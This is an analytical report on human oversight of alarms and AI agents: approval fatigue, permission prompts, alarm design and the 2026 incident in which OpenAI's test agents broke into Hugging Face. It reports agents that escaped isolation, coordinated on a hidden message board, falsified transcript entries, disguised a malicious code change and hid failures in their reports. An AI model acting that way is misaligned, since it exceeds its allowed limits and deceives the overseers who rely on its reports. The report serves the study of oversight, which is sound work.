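An experiment could test this by varying whether the alert is right, how much time participants have, and whether the supervisor speaks from his own evidence, repeats the alert or says nothing. Participants would write down the gauge reading and their private judgment before answering aloud. If the supervisor changed only the spoken answers, the remedy would be to make disagreement easier. If people wrote down a wrong gauge reading after he spoke, he should wait to speak until they have read the gauge.

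## How well can people follow the actions and reports of AI agents?

An AI agent's summary of its own work isn't an independent account, so an operator who reads it has much the same difficulty as one whose manager merely repeats an alert. She also has to judge many actions instead of one recommendation, and every action in a harmful series can look reasonable on its own.

Suppose the waterworks manager asks an agent to reduce needless alerts. The agent saves a copy of the alert settings, raises the threshold for pump 2 to run a test, restarts the monitoring software and deletes the copy to tidy up. An engineer might routinely take any one of these steps, but together they leave pump 2 almost unmonitored, with no record of its old threshold. The agent then writes, "Alerts reduced by 40%. All tests passed." Both statements are true. To catch the mistake, the operator has to remember the raised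 threshold when she sees the agent delete the copy.

### Thirty-six seconds per request

Many agents stop to ask for a person's approval before taking certain actions. Suppose one operator oversees 50 agents. Each makes 20 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or changing a file) an hour, and one call in ten needs her approval. She gets 50 × 20 × 0.1 = 100 requests an hour, or one every 36 seconds.

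If a proper check takes four minutes, a reviewer can check 15 requests an hour. Each request also follows about nine other calls by the same agent that she never saw. If she read all the requests and these earlier calls, she would have 3.6 seconds per call. About half an hour passes between two requests from the same agent. Meanwhile she handles about 49 requests from other agents, so she may well have forgotten what the first agent was doing.

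Working slightly faster doesn't prevent a backlog, because requests don't arrive evenly. If she needs 30 seconds per request on average, the average wait before she gets to one would be 2.5 minutes under the standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and exponentially varying review times. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and found that four wait indefinitely for an answer. So the software often sets no deadline, and the pressure comes from the queue and from the work that can't continue until she answers.

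### What people approve

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The article doesn't report how long they spend on each prompt.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely. But users may reject a plan because they would like the work done another way, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

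Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. They did coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The researchers also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of a person. The article gives enough figures to fill in the whole comparison:

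| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either had been enough to stop the command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People often call this approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But the article doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so it isn't clear whether they got worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones (a drop in sensitivity, or d′) or only became more willing to approve commands in general (a change in criterion). Their d′ would have fallen from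 about 0.9 to 0.2 if they refused 3% of safe commands throughout, but would have stayed at about 0.9 if that share fell from 3% to 0.5%.

The 13.6% may also underestimate how much developers catch at work, because the testers weren't protecting their own projects and faced no consequences for a wrong approval. Anthropic also had a reason to favour auto mode, since it published these results to explain why it was making that mode the default.

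The company's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, a model grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and some may approve actions by hand because their work is risky.

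Requests can also give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a prompt to run a routine-looking script doesn't show what the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common prompt in products, a single line with the raw command, is also the least informative.

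Fatigue is only one reason people approve an agent's requests, as it is with ignored alerts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that some keep approving because they have work to deliver. Refusing can also leave people uncertain. One practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

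### Watching an agent work

User studies suggest that people miss agents' mistakes even when they look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects (faults that cause no obvious error). The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how sure they felt. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed silent defects.

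They missed the defects in different ways. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. Others had evidence of the defect but misread it, much like the engineering students who opened every reading they needed and still ordered the wrong repair. A longer log would help neither group much, because the first needs to know what to look for and the second already had the evidence.

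*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. The time saved could matter to someone handling 100 requests an hour, but the added confidence could do harm if it leads her to stop checking sooner.

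In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw an agent on web pages designed to manipulate users. They couldn't judge whether the agent had examined the manipulative parts of a page. An agent that notices a trick and avoids it may look the same to an observer as one that avoids it by chance.

### An agent's account of its own work

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that the agent usually writes the reason shown in an approval request, so a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation. The agent's final report may also be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites experiments in which agents hid failures by presenting unsupported results or fabricating files.

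Suppose an agent fails at 10 out of 100 tasks and reports half of those failures as successes. Five of its 95 reports of success are then false, so the chance that a task failed is about 5% when the agent reports success, compared with 10% across all tasks. But an operator who investigates only the reported failures will find just half of the actual ones.

Passi and two colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. That is reasonable if a person wrote good tests beforehand. But if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may be based on the same misunderstanding of the task, so the code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

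### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design agents makes oversight fail, and that the failure gets worse over time. An agent takes more steps than a person can follow, and it asks for her approval so often that she stops examining the requests. She also does less of the work herself, so she loses the skill needed to spot mistakes. If developers then train agents on her approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed reports that a tired person will accept.

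The argument extends what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare emergencies, for which they are then out of practice. The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for AI agents varies from step to step:

| Step | Evidence about agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People can't keep up with the actions | Interviews with developers | Research on attention and mental workload |
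| They stop examining what they approve | Anthropic's description of its users, and users' own accounts | A 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several drones |
| They lose the skills that oversight needs | Users' own accounts | Doctors using AI in colonoscopy, people writing essays with a chatbot, and a 1995 study of automation |
| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Agents that conceal failures | Studies of chatbots that flatter users |

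The first step is well supported, and the arithmetic alone makes it likely. Anthropic's experiment adds support for the second, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. It provides no evidence about the third, because a decline within one session could disappear after a night's sleep.

Most evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from people who let AI do part of their work rather than people who supervise it. The essay writers who used a chatbot had reduced brain connectivity, but one would expect a person's brain to do less while a machine does some of the writing. A direct test would measure how well people find an agent's mistakes before and after several months of supervising it, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

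The fourth step is a conjecture, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers, but the paper cites no experiment in which approvals from tired reviewers made an agent's reports more misleading.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to learn how they behave.

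However, harm can fall even as oversight weakens, if the agent takes dangerous actions less often. If 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous and a person catches 17% of those, the ones that get through make up 0.83% of all actions. If only 0.3% of a better agent's actions are dangerous and the person catches 5% of those, the figure falls to about 0.29%. The paper's argument is strongest where a single missed action could be disastrous.

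### Letting software sort the events first

If people can't examine 100 requests an hour, software could handle the routine ones and refer only the unfamiliar ones to a person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between repeatedly approving requests themselves and using an AI reviewer they have little or no control over.

Suppose one of the operator's 100 hourly requests is dangerous. An automated check flags 89% of dangerous requests and 5% of safe ones, and sends her only the requests it flags. She then gets about six requests an hour, with ten minutes for each, and 15% of them are dangerous instead of 1%. To match the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught, she would need to catch only about 15% of the dangerous requests that reach her. If the extra time let her catch 80% of those, she and the check together would stop 71% of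 all dangerous requests.

That is still less than the 89% the check would stop if it blocked everything it flagged. The operator can release a dangerous action by mistake, and she never sees the ones the check missed. She mainly helps by letting through the five harmless requests an hour that the check would otherwise block. Whether her review is worthwhile depends on how much those requests matter.

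The check also has to catch unfamiliar problems. Every step that weakened the waterworks monitoring was ordinary, so a check that looked at one action at a time might approve them all. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what deliberately ambiguous instructions allowed. An agent and a check that use similar models may also misread an instruction in the same way.

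Calling in a person only when something is odd brings back Bainbridge's problem. Gaube and colleagues note that a person can take over safely only if she knows enough about the situation. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have followed the work for hours. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with Anthropic's results if people are more attentive when they review a few important actions than when they approve dozens of trivial ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

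### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists several earlier signals that people or monitoring tools had picked up:

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
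|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not stated |
| 27 June | Security alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders and on-call staff | Traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Alert after a shared software store had failed | Incident responders | Found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the store offline |
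| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI staff | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Incident responders | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials that Hugging Face had also found stolen | Both companies | Connected the two investigations |

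OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI recognised its agents' likely role nine days after the intrusion began, four days after Hugging Face announced it and one day after the alert of 19 July. People could have recognised in May and June that agents were going beyond their limits. The attack hadn't happened yet, so the 55 days from the first sighting in May don't measure the delay in recognising the attack.

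On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked the scanning to agents that were using a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Either the finding hadn't reached those leaders, or it had reached them in a form that didn't seem important.

The report doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doesn't explain this either in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), because OpenAI's own investigation process was outside that study's scope.

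One possible explanation is that the staff expected agents in a hacking test to behave like hackers. Suppose scanning occurs in 90% of runs in which agents exceed their limits and in 30% of ordinary cybersecurity runs. Scanning would then be only three times as likely in a bad run. If an office computer did the same scanning 90% of the time when something was wrong and one time in 1,000 otherwise, scanning would be 900 times as likely when something was wrong. The published facts fit either of two readings: the staff correctly treated the alert as weak evidence, or they used "it's only the evaluation" to explain away evidence that should have worried them.

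Hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several of them, while OpenAI says some could have triggered an earlier response. Neither says how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI also says its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That might have helped, but the staff did get an alert on 27 June, and the difficulty was deciding what it meant.

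### Reading the record afterwards

Even weeks later, people struggled to read what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted, and about 1,300 long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Reading just the messages and files, at ten seconds each, would have taken 194 hours, more than the 144 hours that three people have in six eight-hour days.

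The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the intrusion. These agents wrote over 1,000 pages of analysis, which the researchers could only partly check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the original agents had falsified, though the cases METR found were small and easy to spot.

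The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without the agents.

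## What helps people read AI outputs correctly when time is short?

Most remedies for overreliance get people to check the machine more carefully, and checking takes time. An operator with one minute can benefit from such a remedy only if it is quick, someone has done the work before the alert, or it gives her more time. Few of the main experiments on these remedies compared longer and shorter deadlines, so many of the results below may not apply to her.

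### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a problem before they accept the machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and rules that a doctor must name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

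The best-known test with AI advice is by Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw them. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient:

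| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The 49% is for the same questions, answered without seeing the AI's mistake.)

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing would therefore suit an aid whose rare mistakes are dangerous better than one whose mistakes are all equally harmful.

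The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. If they work equally well, the button is the best choice for a hurried operator, because a click takes a second and the wait would use half of her minute. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people only part of an explanation while they looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected a text. People relied on wrong answers less with a partial explanation than with none, but *AI Watchdog* reports that partial explanations worked less well than complete ones.

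In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, participants under a deadline overrelied on AI advice less when they answered before seeing it, but they took longer and scored about the same. An operator might need less time if she only had to report whether the flow gauge read "normal" or "low" before seeing the AI's diagnosis. She would have to check the most useful piece of evidence, but wouldn't have to solve the whole problem alone.

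### Showing how the machine reached its advice

A more transparent system shows people more about how it reached its advice, so that they can spot mistakes in its reasoning. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether this helps people in a hurry, using a task that involved sending unmanned vehicles on missions. Participants used the automated advice more accurately when the system was more transparent, but greater transparency did not reduce the harm from the 12-second deadline.

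A transparent display may still be worth having under a deadline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shorter deadline lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% with a basic display and from 88% to 78% with a transparent one. The loss is ten points with either display, but hurried people are eight points more accurate with the transparent one.

The information has to be quick to use. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If the waterworks screen shows the current flow and its normal range beside the diagnosis, the operator can compare them in a second or two. She might spend half a minute reading a paragraph about how the model weighs its sensors and still not know whether the pump is running.

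### Letting people see the aid fail

Training can include cases in which the aid is wrong, so that people learn from experience to check it. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. Those who had met rare failures of the aid in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not always enough. The experiment was too small to show whether the training also stopped people from following wrong diagnoses. Checking alone may not stop them, since in Manzey's later experiment with a space capsule, most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it.

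The training takes place before a shift, but the extra checking takes up part of the operator's minute, and she may have to skip it in a real emergency. Trainers could therefore teach her which one or two readings best reveal a particular kind of mistake, and have her practise under the time limit she would face at work.

The failures in training also have to resemble those of the real aid. If half the diagnoses in training are wrong but only one in a hundred is wrong at work, people may learn to reject good advice. A software update can make the training out of date, because the new version may fail on different cases.

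### Warnings and accountability

Telling people that an aid can fail takes less effort than letting them experience a failure. *Check the box!*, the 2023 experiment on personnel selection, compared such a warning with a reminder of responsibility. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and had to choose the best five. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

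One group read only how the dashboard worked. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check the dashboard's assessments. A third group read that EU data-protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to check the assessments, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic information | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
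|---|---|---|---|
| Pages of detailed ratings opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking, but only four of the 18 comparisons with the basic group were significant. The reminder of responsibility made no significant difference to checking. Neither improved people's choices, perhaps because the basic group already chose more than four of the five best applicants, leaving little room for improvement. People who read the warning still rated their own decisions more highly. Participants had up to ten minutes for each job, so the results are weak evidence about decisions made in seconds.

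Accountability has worked better elsewhere. In flight simulations that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students showed less automation bias when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The readers of the data-protection notice also expected questions, but a paragraph about the law may have been less vivid. *Check the box!* offers another explanation, based on earlier research: people do better when they are responsible for how they decide than for the outcome.

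In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether holding professional pilots accountable improved their performance, and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. Professional pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter can add little accountability. The same is probably true of control-room operators.

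Accountability may also change an operator's threshold for acting without improving her judgment. If her manager criticises every needless shutdown, she will want more evidence before she stops the line, and may spend her minute looking for it.

Teaching people about automation bias had a clearer effect in Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews. According to the version published in 2000, training that explained the bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors (following a wrong instruction from the system) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). People who know about the bias can question an instruction on the screen, but nothing reminds them to look when no alert sounds.

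### Redesigning alarms

Designers can save an operator time by deciding beforehand which events deserve her attention. At the waterworks, the detector's sensitive threshold produces more alerts than she can check, and the strict one flags fewer faults. A graded alarm uses both, labeling an event "probable" if it passes the strict threshold and "possible" if it passes only the sensitive one.

| Design | Alerts per shift | Share that are real | Faults she finds, out of 10 |
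|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 209 | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| Strict | 28 | 28% | 7.9 |
| Graded | 28 "probable" and 181 "possible" | 28% and 0.9% | 8.7 |

The last column assumes that she finds every fault among the alerts she checks and that, with the graded alarm, she checks the "probable" alerts first. Those take her just under two hours. She then spends another six hours checking as many of the "possible" alerts as she can, and finds fewer than one more fault on average. If she learns to ignore the "possible" alerts, the graded alarm does no better than the strict one and shows her 181 more alerts.

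Experiments support using graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, when people have other work to do. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz had people follow a moving target while a graded alarm signalled to them in colours or spoken words. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. In 2014 Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found that people complied more with a graded alarm than with an ordinary one and did better at both their tasks. Doing two things at once resembles work in a control room, but neither experiment tested the effect of a shorter deadline.

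In 2014 Boston Medical Center reported that changing the settings of heart monitors had cut audible alarms on one ward by 89%. The figure compares the ward before and after the change, and a lower count doesn't show that nurses noticed more emergencies.

When one failure sets off dozens of alerts, software can group them by their likely cause. Instead of 40 separate alerts, the operator might see "Loss of power to pump 2" with 39 consequences listed below it. This could save her minutes, but it means the software has done much of the diagnosis for her. At Three Mile Island, a heading such as "Too much water in the reactor" would have reinforced the crew's mistaken belief. A safer display would show readings that don't fit the proposed cause outside the group.

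### Procedures for teams

In aviation, crew resource management trains crews to share information and challenge one another. Hospitals have adopted similar methods. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported on a programme that trained surgical teams at US veterans' hospitals to hold briefings, use checklists and speak up. Annual deaths after surgery fell by 18% at 74 hospitals that had taken part and by 7% at 34 that had not yet done so. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the study can't show which of the programme's several methods helped.

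Merely requiring staff to adopt a procedure may also achieve little. In 2009 an international study of eight hospitals found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when teams began using a safety checklist. But in 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists.

A 2013 experiment by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues provides stronger evidence for emergencies. Seventeen operating-room teams dealt with simulated crises such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Teams missed 6% of the critical steps when they had checklists for these crises and 23% when they worked from memory. Evidently, the checklists prevented more errors than the time spent using them caused. But a checklist helps people remember what to do once they know what kind of crisis they have, so the experiment offers less support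 for using one to interpret an ambiguous alert.

At the waterworks, the operator could read out the raw values before anyone interprets them: "Flow 400, pump current zero, chlorine falling." This takes about five seconds and gives others a chance to notice a reading that doesn't fit. Many hospitals use a script called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), which also puts facts before conclusions. This practice is sensible and common, but its separate effect on diagnosis under a deadline hasn't been tested, and a test of the whole SBAR script can't show whether the order matters.

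The supervisor could then speak last. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts when their leader held back an opinion and encouraged discussion than when the leader gave an opinion at the start. The experiment didn't involve alarms, and more suggestions don't necessarily lead to a better decision. Asch's finding that people conform less when they answer privately also supports having the supervisor speak last. But if the supervisor has just spoken to the mechanic, he should say so immediately and keep only his interpretation for later.

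A team could also assign someone to look for evidence against its current explanation, though in 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement did more than an assigned devil's advocate to stop groups from favouring information that supported their first preference. A more specific assignment might work better, such as finding one reading that should look different if the pump has failed.

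That assignment would also give the second person a separate job. In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone, although both members watched the instruments. They might have done better if one had handled the aid's messages while the other read the gauges without seeing those messages. A waterworks with one person on the night shift can't use any of these procedures unless someone else is available by phone, and the call may take longer than the minute the operator has.

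### Buying time

Sometimes the operator can get more than a minute to decide. She might be able to divert water into an empty tank while she checks the pump. Diverting it is safe if the tank has enough room and the town has enough water stored. She could also start with a reversible action, such as turning on the standby pump, which does little harm if the alert is false.

Suppose the chance of a fault is 40%, a needless shutdown does 1 unit of harm and a missed fault does 4. Diverting the water does 0.1 units of harm, and after a four-minute check she decides correctly 95% of the time. If she leaves the line running while she checks and the fault is real, half the harm happens before she finishes.

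| Choice | Average harm |
|---|---|
| Keep the line running without checking | 1.60 |
| Keep it running while she checks | 0.87 |
| Shut the line at once | 0.60 |
| Divert the water while she checks | 0.21 |

If she has a tank, she should therefore divert the water and check. If she doesn't, she should shut the line immediately, even though the pump is probably fine, because waiting does more harm here than a shutdown. If she can restart the line within minutes, the shutdown can itself serve as a holding state.

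Delay is most dangerous when the problem keeps getting worse, as with severe bleeding or two aircraft on a collision course. A holding state can also become unsafe. In January 1990, air traffic controllers kept Avianca Flight 52 in holding patterns for more than an hour on its way to New York. The plane later ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 73 people. A tank that takes 20 minutes to fill also sets a time limit, so the display should show how much time is left.

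AI agents are often easier to pause than pumps or aircraft. An operator who doesn't understand an agent's request can pause the agent and keep a copy of its files, though this usually loses some work. After the scanning alert of 27 June, a pause would have given OpenAI's staff time to find out whether the agents had exceeded their limits, but it might also have been one of many needless pauses.

Even short pauses take up too much time if people use them too often. Four-minute holds for all 209 waterworks alerts would take almost 14 hours, longer than an eight-hour shift, while holds for only the 28 strict ones would take less than two. Engineers therefore have to design the alarm and the holding state together. They also have to authorize the operator in advance to use the holding state, because otherwise she could spend her whole minute trying to reach someone who can approve it.

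### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, those people must be able to interpret, override and stop a system, and to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on its output, which is known as automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments moved the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, including AI safety components in water supply and systems for selecting job applicants. The later date covers AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, such as many medical devices.

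Awareness alone may not achieve Article 14's purpose. In the personnel experiment, people who read about the dashboard's errors checked more but chose no better. In Skitka's crew experiment, learning about automation bias did not reduce omission errors. An operator can also know about the bias and still have no time to open the log. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules for human oversight barely address whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision.

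*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the bias to users, technical design and organisations. Awareness addresses only the users' part. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. For the waterworks operator, that power could depend on a gauge she can read at a glance, a tank with spare room and permission to use the tank.

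When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, Article 14 also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person who has heard the first one's conclusion may add little. Even working separately, two people can make the same mistake if they check the same misleading image.

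Providers and employers could measure whether people catch a system's errors instead of assuming that informed people will. Airports already run a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice them. A waterworks could add wrong diagnoses and unannounced faults to simulator sessions, with the same one-minute limit as in a real emergency. It could count how often operators follow the wrong diagnoses, miss the faults, or reject correct advice.
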